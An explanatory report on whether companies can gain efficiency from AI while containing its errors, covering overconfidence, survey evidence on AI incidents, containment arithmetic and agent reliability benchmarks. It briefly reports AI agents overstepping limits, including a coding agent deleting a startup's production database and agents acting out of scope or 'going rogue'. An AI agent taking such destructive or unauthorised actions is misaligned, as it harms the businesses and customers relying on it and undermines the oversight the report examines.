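# Business confidence in AI: whether companies can take the efficiency gains and still contain errors quickly

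## The two-part belief and what would make it true

Many companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work such as answering customers, writing software, ordering stock and paying refunds. They often do so because they believe both that AI will save time and money and that, if it goes wrong, the company will notice, stop it and repair the damage before losing much. The second part of this belief matters a lot because few buyers expect AI to be free of error. Buyers accept it because they expect the errors to stay small.

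Companies already act on this belief, though with some doubts. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers, and over half said their AI can act on its own (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The belief can also change quickly. The technology site VentureBeat surveyed firms that have autonomous AI. The share that let it change live software with only automated checks, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

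### Three claims

Stated that loosely, the belief is hard to prove wrong. It helps to split it into three claims and ask what would test each.

The first claim is that AI brings a net gain. Over a fixed period, the work it does or speeds up has to be worth more than its total cost, including mistakes and the staff time spent on checking. Usage figures aren't enough to show this. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), a consultant's proposal for measuring whether AI changes how people work, cites data from ActivTrak, which sells workforce-monitoring software, on more than 120,000 workers. About 82% of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% reached the point where it was a consistent part of their workflow. A company could therefore report high retention as a success when hardly any of its work had changed. To test the claim, it would have to compare finished work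 and total cost with and without AI.

The second claim is that the company can contain errors quickly. The company has to define "quickly" beforehand as a specific number of hours or dollars. A real or staged failure will then show whether the company stays within that limit.

The third claim is that the first two hold at once, with the same staff and budget. Companies rely on this claim, but it is easy to miss because each of the others is easy to satisfy alone. A company can save the most labor by checking nothing, or catch the most errors by checking everything. Suppose a service handles 600 refund cases an hour and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking every case then takes 20 people at all times, and much of the saving is probably gone. A pilot in which engineers watched every output may show good containment, and a lightly supervised rollout may show good savings, but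 even together they don't show that the company can have both at once.

### Advising and acting

How quickly a mistake causes a loss depends on what the system is allowed to do. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts on other systems, for example by sending, buying, changing or deleting things. In *Trustworthy agents*, the AI developer Anthropic distinguishes agents from chatbots by the loop they work in, where they plan, act, observe the result, adjust and repeat.

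The same underlying model can be used to advise people or to act for them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, separates decision support systems, which give people information for a decision, from transaction agents, which carry out financial or commercial actions. Software that recommends a refund belongs in the first class, and software with permission to pay it belongs in the second, even if both are wrong equally often. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* gives the example of a hypothetical purchasing agent, where letting it read a supplier's catalogue is a separate decision from letting it place orders without approval.

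When a system only advises, a person has a chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect, although people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. When the system acts, any human review comes after the effect. McGraw Hill's *The Business Risks of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a startup's production database, which held its live business data.

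Advice from AI can still cost a company money if the person who receives it can't recognize an error. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after flying. The airline's policy required approval before travel, but it had to pay after a 2024 Canadian ruling, according to SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?* The chatbot took no action in any system, but only the customer saw its answer, and he had no particular reason to doubt it. Companies can therefore judge a deployment by whether someone able to recognize an error sees it before it takes effect.

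Freedom to act also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, describes a scale from a single automated task, with everything else under direct oversight, to level five, the highest, where all tasks are automated with no oversight. It notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. Autonomy is increasing, at least in software. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, was working for longer without intervention.

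### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is belief in a system, or in one's own control of it, that is stronger than the record supports. Psychologists used the word for several different things until *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated them. The distinctions matter here because a company can show one kind of overconfidence without the others.

**Overestimation** is rating one's performance, chance of success or level of control higher than it is. Starbucks is a likely example. It rolled out an AI stock tool that it believed would fix product shortages, then announced after nine months that it would remove the tool from every location. SAN reports that workers had complained that the tool confused oat milk with whole milk.

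The phrase "level of control" puts the containment claim under this heading too. In the research that Moore and Healy review, people overestimate their control mostly when they have little of it, and tend to underestimate it when they have a lot. If companies behave the same way, those least able to contain an error will be the most likely to overrate their ability to do so. There is a hint of this in a report by the data-protection vendor Veeam, which Help Net Security's *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed* (2026) summarizes. In that report, chief executives are far more confident than their heads of security and IT that the company has a complete picture of every AI system in use. At least one of the two groups must be poorly calibrated, but the survey alone doesn't show which.

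Overestimation doesn't require vanity. Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 ten-question quizzes and estimate their scores before seeing the answers. On hard quizzes the students got 0.71 questions right on average and thought they had got 1.50. On easy ones they got 8.86 and thought 8.64. The explanation is that people have only a vague impression of how they did, so they blend it with what they expected beforehand:

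estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w on the prior expectation lies between zero and one, and it is larger when people trust their impression less. When a task turns out harder than expected, the blended estimate is too high. Suppose a company expected a system to be right 95% of the time, but the true figure is 85%, and the complaints and anecdotes that reach management also suggest 85% on average. If w is one half, the company will believe 90%. Students grading their own quizzes differ from executives judging software, so this is only a hypothesis about companies. But it suggests that better measurement would help more than telling people to be humble.

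**Overplacement** is thinking that one is better than others when one isn't, or by more than one is. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, describes it in people deciding whether to enter a market: they overplaced themselves in easy markets, and where entry looked difficult too few went in. The equivalent in AI would be a company that reads about a competitor's failed chatbot and concludes that its own will do better because its people are better. That might be true, which is why Moore and Healy subtract the real difference from the believed one:

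overplacement = (own expected score − others' expected score) − (own actual score − others' actual score)

If the company expects to get 98% of cases right and its rivals to get 94%, but the true figures are 95% and 94%, it thinks it leads by four points when it leads by one, so it overplaces itself by three. The pattern in easy markets is a reason to watch for overplacement with tools that anyone can set up in an afternoon.

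**Overprecision** is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to estimate a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, by giving a range they are 90% sure contains the right answer. Those ranges contain it less than half the time. Zillow, the American property company, may be a business example. It built a housing business on automated valuations and took a $304 million write-down when that business collapsed, according to CX Today's *AI Reputational Risk*. Valuations that are right on average can still ruin a buyer who treats each one as exact, but the size of the loss doesn't show whether Zillow did so.

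### Overconfident or merely unlucky

The same caution applies to nearly every corporate AI failure. In a second text, *Overconfidence*, Collins observes that stories blaming someone's fall on overconfidence rarely include any assessment of their confidence from before the fall. He adds that evidence of one form of overconfidence is not evidence of another. For example, the fact that most people rate themselves as better-than-average drivers doesn't show that overconfidence led somebody into a disastrous merger.

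To tell overconfidence from bad luck, we need predictions written down in advance, each with a stated level of confidence, and enough outcomes to compare them with. This comparison tests calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of predictions that come true. If a company is well calibrated, about 90% of the things it says it is 90% sure of should come true.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a team is 95% sure it would notice any given fault within an hour. Missing one fault is almost no evidence of overconfidence, because a team that did notice 95% of faults in time would still miss one in twenty. Now suppose the company plants 20 faults, one at a time, and the team misses four. A team with a true 95% success rate would miss four or more in fewer than two out of a hundred such series, so overconfidence is a much better explanation than luck.

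Each form of overconfidence needs different records to detect. A company can detect overestimation by checking whether its forecasts are higher than its results on average, and overprecision by checking whether too few results fall inside its stated ranges. To detect overplacement, it also needs its rivals' results, which they have little reason to publish.

Public incidents seldom come with any of this. In March 2026 Amazon's retail site had several severe outages in one week, one of which blocked checkout and account access for six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents pointed to a trend of incidents tied to AI-assisted code changes. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. The cause is disputed, and without a forecast from before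 the outages there is nothing to compare them with. Withdrawn projects are also hard to interpret without a forecast. Karin Klein of the venture firm Bloomberg Beta told a panel, in remarks quoted by SAN, that many early experiments are bound not to work. She invests in such companies and so has an interest in saying this, but the logic holds, because a company that starts ten pilots expecting seven to fail is well calibrated when seven fail. Starbucks would likewise not have been overconfident if it had privately given its stock tool a 40% chance of success.

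Some overconfidence may also serve the employer. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) builds a mathematical model in which a firm picks an employee by how strongly he reacts to what he observes. If a well-calibrated employee would react too weakly, for example because he is attached to the status quo, the firm does better with an overprecise one. If the employee and the firm want the same thing, distorted beliefs only do harm. The argument might apply to adopting AI, where an overconfident manager starts projects that cautious colleagues would never try. It is much harder to apply to containment, because the manager's confidence does not change how long it takes to discover a fault.

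### Noticing, stopping and undoing

Containment consists of three steps, and a company can be good at one and hopeless at the next.

- **Noticing.** The time to notice runs from the first wrong action until someone responsible knows of it. An alarm that nobody reads doesn't end it.
- **Stopping.** The time to stop runs from that moment until the system makes no more wrong actions. It includes finding a person with the authority to switch the system off.
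- **Undoing.** The company returns data or a system to its earlier state (a rollback), recovers money and puts things right with customers. For some actions, such as a disclosure or a deletion without a backup, no rollback exists.

People tend to treat detecting, containing and undoing an error as one step. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm working for the security vendor Cequence, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 32.2% said they could "detect and contain" an out-of-scope action within minutes. That answer combines the time to detect an action with the time to contain it, which may differ by weeks, and it doesn't cover undoing the action. Being able to halt an agent in one second doesn't help until someone notices the problem.

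A simple formula puts the steps together:

**loss = wrong actions per hour × cost of each × (time to notice + time to stop) + cost of repair**

A hypothetical refund agent handles 600 cases an hour, day and night. A fault makes 5% of its decisions wrong, and each wrong decision costs $40, so the company issues 30 wrong refunds and loses $1,200 an hour. The table shows how the damage depends on when the company notices the fault, assuming it then needs half an hour to stop the agent.

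| Invented refund agent | Noticed after 1 hour | Noticed after 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of faulty running | 1.5 | 504.5 |
| Wrong refunds | 45 | 15,135 |
| Loss before repair | $1,800 | $605,400 |
| Cases to search for the wrong ones | 900 | 302,700 |

The fault and the time taken to stop it are the same in both columns. Cutting that time from half an hour to zero would save $600 in either case, which is a third of the loss in the first column and a negligible share of the loss in the second.

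The last row concerns the repair term, which the dollar figures leave out. The cost of repair grows with every hour the agent is faulty, because the wrong refunds look like the right ones and someone has to search everything the agent did in that time. If the company recovers some of the money, the cost of each wrong refund falls, but the cost of repair rises.

A lower error rate gives limited protection if the fault runs for weeks. If the fault spoiled only 0.5% of cases instead of 5%, but ran for the same three weeks because rarer errors are harder to spot, the loss would be about $60,500. That is more than 30 times the loss from the 5% fault when someone caught it within an hour.

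The formula also shows what particular controls do. Market Business News recommends spending boundaries, records and a way to interrupt mistakes for its purchasing agent. Spending boundaries cap the cost of each action, and an interrupt shortens the time to stop. Records make the repair cheaper, but they shorten the time to notice only if somebody looks at them.

Its weak point is the assumption that every wrong action does the same amount of damage. That is roughly true of refunds, but it can be badly wrong for agents that work on connected systems. Futurism's *Companies That Adopted AI Agents Alarmed* relays an account by Sayali Patil, a network engineer, of agents built to fix slow connections. An agent restarted a server while three other services were handling heavy traffic through it, and the disruption to those services far exceeded the original slowdown. That single action did nearly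 all of the damage, so noticing it quickly would not have helped much. The amount of damage depended on what else was running at the time, which the agent did not fully know.

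## What companies say about their AI, and what they report going wrong

Very few companies publish how long they took to notice a fault in their AI or what the repair cost, so surveys are the main evidence on whether companies' confidence matches their experience. Most of these surveys come from firms that sell AI, security software, advice or certification, and those firms have reason to make buyers worry about control. Their numbers are still useful, but it matters a lot who answered and how the sponsor worded the question.

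### Trust in unreviewed output

Workiva, which sells software for financial and sustainability reporting, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals across four world regions. In its *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (August 2026), 84% of executives say they are "at least somewhat confident" that AI output is accurate even if nobody has checked it, and 26% say internal audits have detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. Only 847 of the respondents were top executives (the "C-suite"), and it is unclear from the release whether "executives" means those 847 or all respondents.

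The two figures add up to 110%, so at least 10% of the executives, and possibly as many as 26%, trusted unreviewed output even though their own audits had found errors that got out. Only 11% believe their data quality is sufficient for AI use, so at least 73% have some confidence in the unreviewed output of systems that run on data they don't consider good enough.

An executive could truthfully give both answers without being overconfident, because "somewhat confident" is a weak claim. They might think AI drafts are right 95% of the time and still expect an audit to find an occasional error. The 26% is also not an error rate, because companies can only report these errors if their audits find them. A company with poor audits will therefore appear to have few errors.

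Small changes in wording can also reverse the meaning. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, wrote that the audits had caught the mistakes before they reached outsiders or the board, which would be successful containment, but Workiva's own release describes the opposite.

### Failures, and the processes for handling them

BSI, the British national standards body, asked about a much wider range of problems. For its report *The cost of AI failure*, the polling firm FocalData surveyed 1,287 business leaders, from managers to top executives, in nine countries and seven industries in August 2026. Failures included hallucinations (false statements that AI presents as fact), wrong information given to customers, inappropriate chatbot replies and agents that didn't work as intended. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports that 75% of the leaders said their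 organization had experienced a failure in the past year, and 92% of those had experienced more than one.

Among organizations that had a failure, 44% lost working time, 30% had a security breach, 27% lost money and 21% suffered damage to their reputation. About one in five organizations in the whole sample therefore lost money. The 75% figure includes failures as minor as a chatbot reply that wasted someone's afternoon and as serious as a leak of customer records.

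Only 47% of the organizations BSI surveyed have a process for managing AI incidents, so at least 28% had a failure in the past year and still have no such process. Yet 65% say they properly apply a policy for safe AI use that meets standards, so at least 18% claim such a policy but lack an incident process. Some of them may handle AI faults through their ordinary IT procedures, which would make them better prepared than these figures suggest.

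The Japanese results are a reason to be cautious about the 65%. Only 35% of Japanese leaders say they properly apply a safe-use policy that meets standards, yet Japanese companies had failures about as often as the whole sample (74% against 75%). Slightly more of them also have an AI governance program (40% against 38%), meaning standing arrangements for approving systems, assigning responsibility and monitoring results. The more likely explanation seems to be that Japanese leaders judge themselves more severely, in which case the 65% partly measures how generously leaders rate their own work. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may have much better policies but get little benefit from them.

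Controls seem to be spreading. The share of leaders who reported a governance program rose from 24% in BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025) to 38% in 2026, and the share who reported a process for managing AI incidents rose from 29% to 47%. Part of the rise may come from a change in the sample, because BSI has added India and the Netherlands to the seven countries covered by its 2025 poll of over 850 leaders. BSI also sells training and certification for an AI management standard, so it benefits when companies feel they lack governance.

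### The estimate that AI failures put 3.6% of revenue at risk

The BSI report's headline figure is that AI failures could put up to 3.6% of market revenue at risk each year. That figure applies only to agents and is the highest of four estimates from an economic model that BSI commissioned from the consultancy Alma Economics. The other estimates are 0.1% for customer-service chatbots, 0.3% for biased or discriminatory decisions, and 2.5% for hallucinations and other false output. All four exclude regulators' fines.

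Mynavi News reports these results without Alma's assumptions, and in a model of this kind the assumptions decide the answer. A simple version would multiply three things:

**revenue at risk = share of revenue that depends on agents × yearly chance of a serious failure × share of that revenue lost when one happens**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents handle 30% of a company's revenue, the chance of a serious failure in a given year is 40%, and such a failure costs 30% of the revenue involved. The expected yearly loss is then 3.6% of total revenue. If each number is half as large, the expected loss is 0.45%, an eighth as much. Few companies have enough experience with agents to know which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

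The survey results also suggest that 3.6% is not a typical loss. Only 13% of the organizations run agents in full production, so most can't be losing that much through agents. A company with $1 billion in revenue would lose $36 million a year at that rate, which would be hard to overlook, yet only 27% of the organizations that had a failure reported any financial loss. The estimate makes most sense as a bad case for a company that depends heavily on agents, and it is too uncertain to use in a budget.

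Another survey, by the AI security vendor WitnessAI (2026), asked vice presidents and top executives what regulatory penalties might cost if a rogue agent exposed sensitive data, and 36% estimated between 3% and 5% of annual revenue. Those are guesses about fines, which Alma excluded, so the survey measures something different, although it seems to support Alma's finding.

### Incidents that reach the board

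The research firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 senior executives for IBM between September 14 and 24, 2026. All worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees, in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. IBM reports that 80% had seen an AI-related incident reach their board or top management in the past year. Its examples of incidents are agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions by AI and security breaches. Of the organizations that had such an incident reach the top, 40% reported changing their AI governance policy or framework in response.

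The 40% is weak evidence of complacency. An incident that reaches the board is partly good news, because somebody noticed it and reported it. Market Business News points out that escalation doesn't show whether the company resolved the problem, and that a company may have retrained staff or altered its software without changing its policy. If the incident stayed within limits the board had already accepted, there may have been no reason to change the policy.

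When companies want to deploy AI faster than their governance is ready for, 33% delay the deployment and 56% continue "within agreed risk limits" while governance catches up. Continuing could be sensible, but only 37% have a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% continue within limits without such an estimate. Some limits may not be financial, such as a ban on using customer data, but a company that has not estimated its potential losses will find it hard to tell when it has exceeded a financial limit.

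Responsibility for agents is also unclear. Nearly all the executives (98%) say their organization has formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked which role was responsible for harm caused by agents, only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. This probably affects confidence too. Help Net Security reports that companies in the Veeam survey were more confident of spotting a misbehaving agent when the security chief was responsible than when several groups shared responsibility without a clear lead.

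### Executives and the people who run the systems

Companies' reported confidence in managing AI risk depends heavily on which employees are surveyed. The security vendor Heimdal (2026) surveyed 1,000 IT professionals, half in the United States and half in the UK, through the polling platform Pollfish in early May. Among the Americans, 29% of top executives and vice presidents said their organization had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level practitioners who manage that risk. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%.

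Heimdal calls both gaps statistically significant, but the evidence for the American one is stronger. A gap that wide would pass the usual significance test with a few dozen people in each group, while the British one would need nearly 200 in each, out of 500 respondents spread over six levels of seniority. Two other companies found gaps in the same direction. Associations Now's *Reports* (2026) quotes Workiva's finding that executives are more likely than practitioners to be "very confident" in AI output that goes into annual reports without human review. Veeam found a similar gap between chief executives and their heads of security and IT.

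Practitioners probably know better, because they see the alerts, near misses and workarounds, most of which are never reported to the board. Heimdal also found that 56% of UK teams with full visibility into how their company uses AI named data leakage as a top concern, compared with 27% of those with no visibility. We'd expect the reverse if practitioners worried mainly because they lacked information. However, the teams that install monitoring may be the ones that were already worried about leaks.

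However, practitioners have blind spots too. They may know one system well and the rest hardly at all, and they may get more staff and tools if management believes the risk is high. Executives are more likely to know what the insurance covers, which losses a supplier has to bear and how large a loss the company could absorb, so they are better judges of whether the company could survive the loss. But "under control" can also mean that the company would notice a faulty agent within the hour. Practitioners are better judges of that because they would have to notice it, so their 7% deserves more weight on containment than the executives' 29%.

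Heimdal reports that in mid-2025 the acting director of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, uploaded documents marked "For Official Use Only" to the public version of ChatGPT. The agency had a use policy, but it did not prevent the upload. The agency's monitoring flagged the activity within a week, which is quick by many standards but too late to keep the documents inside the agency.

### Signs of caution

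Even among the American executives, only about three in ten said that AI risk was under control. Several other surveys also find more caution than talk of reckless adoption suggests.

Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders worldwide in July 2025. Only 6% fully trusted AI agents to run core business processes on their own, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks and 39% kept them to supervised uses or non-core processes (Lichtenberg, 2025, in *HBR*). Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey. Both would gain from wider use of agents, which makes the 6% figure more believable, although Workato can also present its software as the remedy for low trust.

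The 6% and Workiva's 84% are compatible. Workiva counted people who were at least *somewhat* confident that output was accurate, while the Harvard survey counted people who *fully* trusted agents to act alone in the most important parts of the business. A headline writer can make companies look gullible or timid by choosing which level of confidence to report.

Companies are cautious about AI agents, but most think the benefits outweigh the risks. In the Harvard survey, only 12% of respondents felt that their risk and governance controls for agents were fully in place, but 72% said the benefits of agents outweigh the risks. A year later, WitnessAI found that 91% of its respondents were concerned that agents increase their financial risk and 86% had investigated at least one AI-related security or operational incident in the past year, but 64% still believed the value of agents outweighs the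 risks. At least 55% must have held both that concern and that belief. They are accepting a risk they know about, so they are overconfident only if they have misjudged the likelihood or size of the losses, which an opinion survey can't show.

Some companies also limit what agents may do. BCG (2025), a consultancy, cites a survey with MIT Sloan Management Review in which only 10% of companies let agents make decisions. That share is expected to reach 35% within three years. In a newer IBM study with Oxford Economics, described in ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance*, almost 80% of 100 British AI leaders said their organization has areas or tasks where human oversight of decisions is non-negotiable. But 42% said their organization does not clearly define its guardrails or does not apply them consistently. At least about a fifth must have said both, so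 their organizations may not reliably enforce the oversight they call non-negotiable. With only 100 respondents, each figure could be off by eight to ten points.

In a Harris Poll survey for the AI software company Dataiku, reported in TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, 68% of British technology chiefs thought it would take more than 24 hours to identify a rogue agent and limit its impact.

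Companies have doubts about the gains too. EY (2025), which surveyed 975 top executives in 21 countries, found that 79% of its 100 British respondents saw better efficiency and productivity from AI, but only 49% saw cost savings. Saved time doesn't become money until the company puts it to use. In a 2026 survey by the innovation firm Plug and Play, summarized by Associations Now, half of the respondents couldn't yet say whether their AI was paying off, and 31% said the return had met expectations.

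### What such surveys can show

The share of companies that report trouble depends heavily on what counts as trouble. In Paligo's *AI errors hitting business finances and delaying projects globally* (2026), a survey of 411 business leaders, 70% said an AI application in their organization gave a materially wrong answer or took a materially wrong action at least once a month. Only 14% reported a direct financial loss or an effect on revenue over the year. Dataiku asked 685 chief information officers in eight countries whether an agent had violated a policy and affected the business or a customer, and 31% said yes (53% in the UK). In Redwood Software's *77% of Enterprises Have Paid a Price for Ungoverned AI Agents* (2026), the most common consequence was an unexpected cloud computing bill. In a separate IBM study of technology chiefs (2026), organizations averaged 54 agent incidents in a year,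 and respondents rated 17% of them as high severity.

A yes-or-no question about errors in the past year is a particularly poor measure for large companies. A system that makes a mistake in one case out of 10,000 would be very good for most kinds of work. If it handles 100,000 cases a year, it will make about ten mistakes, and there is almost no chance of a year without any. Its owner would be counted in the 75% in BSI's survey or the 80% in IBM's, along with companies whose systems fail every day. The answers show that errors happen, which buyers already expected, but they are not evidence of overconfidence without a forecast to compare them with.

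Unnoticed errors distort the figures in the opposite direction. Companies can't report errors they don't notice, so a low incident count can mean either a reliable system or weak monitoring. A company that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even as its systems get better.

Questions about controls have a similar problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* reports that 81% of the British executives in the EY survey claimed to monitor their AI continuously, and a similar share claimed to have escalation procedures for unexpected agent behavior. BSI's poll from August of the same year found that only 29% of organizations had an incident process. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) cites data on 3,000 companies, of which just 12% had human oversight policies for AI systems. Some of the gap is expected, because EY asked top executives in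 one country, BSI polled business leaders in seven, and the questions differed. But a difference this large suggests that many leaders report having a control when they have only a document or an intention.

The sponsors' interests affect the questions and the headlines more than the raw answers, which independent pollsters such as Censuswide, FocalData and Harris Poll collected. Sponsors also tend to attribute companies' problems with AI to whatever their own product fixes. Paligo supplies businesses with managed content for their AI, and its chief executive says most AI errors are content problems. Redwood, which sells software that coordinates automated work, reports that its customers are 1.4 times as likely as other companies to have a fully prepared and funded plan for connecting AI to existing work. Companies that buy such software may already have been better organized.

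The greatest weakness of these surveys is that few compare a company's confidence with its own record. Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026) reports that 58% of business leaders believe their governance keeps pace with AI adoption, while only 18% have active measures to reduce the risk. Both figures come from a report by the vendor Optro that draws on four surveys conducted between February 2025 and May 2026. They may describe different people at different times, so the gap between them doesn't prove anything. More usefully, Optro's report also found that nearly 30% of organizations had never tested for failures of their agents, so any confidence they have in containing one doesn't come from practice.

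A better survey would ask each company how many serious errors it expects over the next year and how fast it will catch them, then compare those predictions with what happened. Until someone does this, the surveys support only modest conclusions. AI errors are common in large companies, many of which lack basic preparations for them. Senior people feel more in control than the staff who run the systems, but very few companies trust agents completely. Each row of the table uses figures from one survey, and different rows answer different questions.

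| Survey | When and who | Confidence | Trouble and missing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workiva | Published August 2026; 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals | 84% at least somewhat confident in AI output without human review | 26% had errors that reached outsiders or the board; only 11% think their data is good enough |
| BSI, as reported by Mynavi News | August 2026; 1,287 business leaders in nine countries | 65% say they properly apply a safe-use policy that meets standards | 75% had a failure in the past year; 47% have an incident process |
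| IBM, with Censuswide | September 2026; 3,221 senior executives at large organizations | 56% continue within agreed risk limits when governance lags | 80% had an incident reach the board or top management; 40% of those changed policy |
| Heimdal | May 2026; 1,000 IT professionals in the US and UK | AI risk under control: US executives 29%, UK executives 18% | AI risk under control: US practitioners 7%, UK practitioners 11% |
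| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, as reported by Lichtenberg | July 2025; 603 business and technology leaders | 6% fully trust agents with core processes; 72% say benefits outweigh risks | 12% have risk and governance controls fully in place |
| WitnessAI | Published July 2026; vice presidents and top executives | 64% say the value of agents outweighs the risks | 86% investigated an incident; 91% worry about financial risk |
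| Redwood Software | Published October 2026; 300 senior leaders and practitioners | 54% fully prepared to coordinate AI across existing systems | 77% had a negative consequence from an ungoverned agent; 42% have a central register of agents |

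## How reliable deployed AI systems are

The surveys count companies that had an AI failure, but they don't show how often any one system fails. Researchers can measure that by running the same system on the same tasks many times. This measures reliability, or how consistently a system does a task correctly across repeated runs and the mix of cases it handles in real use. Buyers more often see an average test score, and a system can have a high average and still be unreliable.

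### Chained steps and repeated runs

A mistake at any step of an agent's task can spoil the result. If every step has the same chance p of going right, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, then:

**chance of completing n steps without a mistake = pⁿ**

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time. Shortening the task to ten steps raises that to 90%, and improving accuracy to 99.9% per step raises it to about 95% even for all 50 steps.

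An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. If a company gives it eight cases a day, it will get at least one wrong on more than half of days.

Both results assume that mistakes are independent, which is rarely quite true. Agents that correct themselves do better than the formula suggests. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes four out of five. Only 0.2% of steps then leave a lasting mistake, and the agent completes 50 steps correctly about 90% of the time instead of 61%. Self-correction works best when mistakes are easy to see, as when a program produces an error message.

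Failures can also cluster in particular tasks. Two agents can both score 90% on the same 100 tasks but fail in different patterns. An erratic agent fails at random on a tenth of its runs, whatever the task, while a consistent agent always fails the same ten tasks and gets the other 90 right. If each does every task eight times, the erratic agent will get about 43 tasks right every time, and the consistent one 90. The consistent agent is also easier to manage, because a company that knows which ten tasks it fails can give them to people.

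An undetected, consistent fault is dangerous because it affects every case of the same kind. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a login check backwards, so that it blocked the right users and admitted the wrong ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw. A second copy of the same model may not catch such a fault, because it may make the same mistake.

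### What repeated tests find

Researchers score repeated runs in two ways. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it completes every time. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of autonomous agents, treats these scores as upper and lower bounds on performance, and a wide gap between them means that an agent can do a task sometimes but not consistently. Published results often don't show this gap. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only the average success rate, too often from a single run.

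*AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks with incomplete or unclear instructions. When the instructions left a constraint ambiguous, the models GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 each succeeded at least once in three runs on 49.0% of tasks. But GPT-Sol succeeded in all three runs on only 25.5% of tasks, and GLM-5.3 on 31.3%. A buyer who saw only the first score would think the two models were equally good.

Those figures also show that failures are far from independent. If all the tasks were equally hard and every run were independent, a model that succeeded at least once on 49% of tasks would succeed all three times on fewer than 1%. The models actually succeeded all three times on 25 to 31% of tasks, so each must have some tasks it can do almost every time and many others it can almost never do.

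*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers multi-stage analytical work, found the same clustering in newer models. It sorts tasks into three groups: "go", "divert" and "stop". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra either completed a "stop" task on all three attempts or failed it on all three. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents did not complete any task on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11% of them. Repeating those tasks didn't help, because the same failures recurred.

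Companies usually need an agent to do the same kind of task repeatedly with different customers, dates and amounts. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested this on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage internal requests and records, with 33 types of task and ten versions of each. With the model GPT-5.4, an agent that typed commands completed all ten versions of 45.5% of the task types, compared with 15.2% for an agent that worked through web pages, although their average success rates were similar. A third agent, which used a set of ready-made tools, was run on four models. It completed at least one version of 33 to 55% of the task types, depending on the model, but never all ten versions of any type.

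A pilot that tries one or two examples of each task could easily miss that an agent handles only some versions of the task. An agent that handles seven of ten versions correctly has about an even chance of passing two trials. If it passed both, the company would discover its failures on the other three versions in live use.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the broadest study of whether reliability is improving. It uses two tests to evaluate 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50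 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

The researchers ran each task five times to see whether the outcome changed. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and deliberately made some of the agent's tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used the results to calculate a reliability score between zero and one, giving equal weight to consistency, robustness (coping with changed conditions) and predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results).

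Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* concludes that two years of progress have brought only small gains in reliability. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, while the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the GAIA benchmark, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

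The conclusion that reliability lags accuracy is probably right, but comparing the two ranges exaggerates the gap. Accuracy started much lower and had more room to rise. Between the worst and best figures, the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability, so reliability still lags on this measure, but by less.

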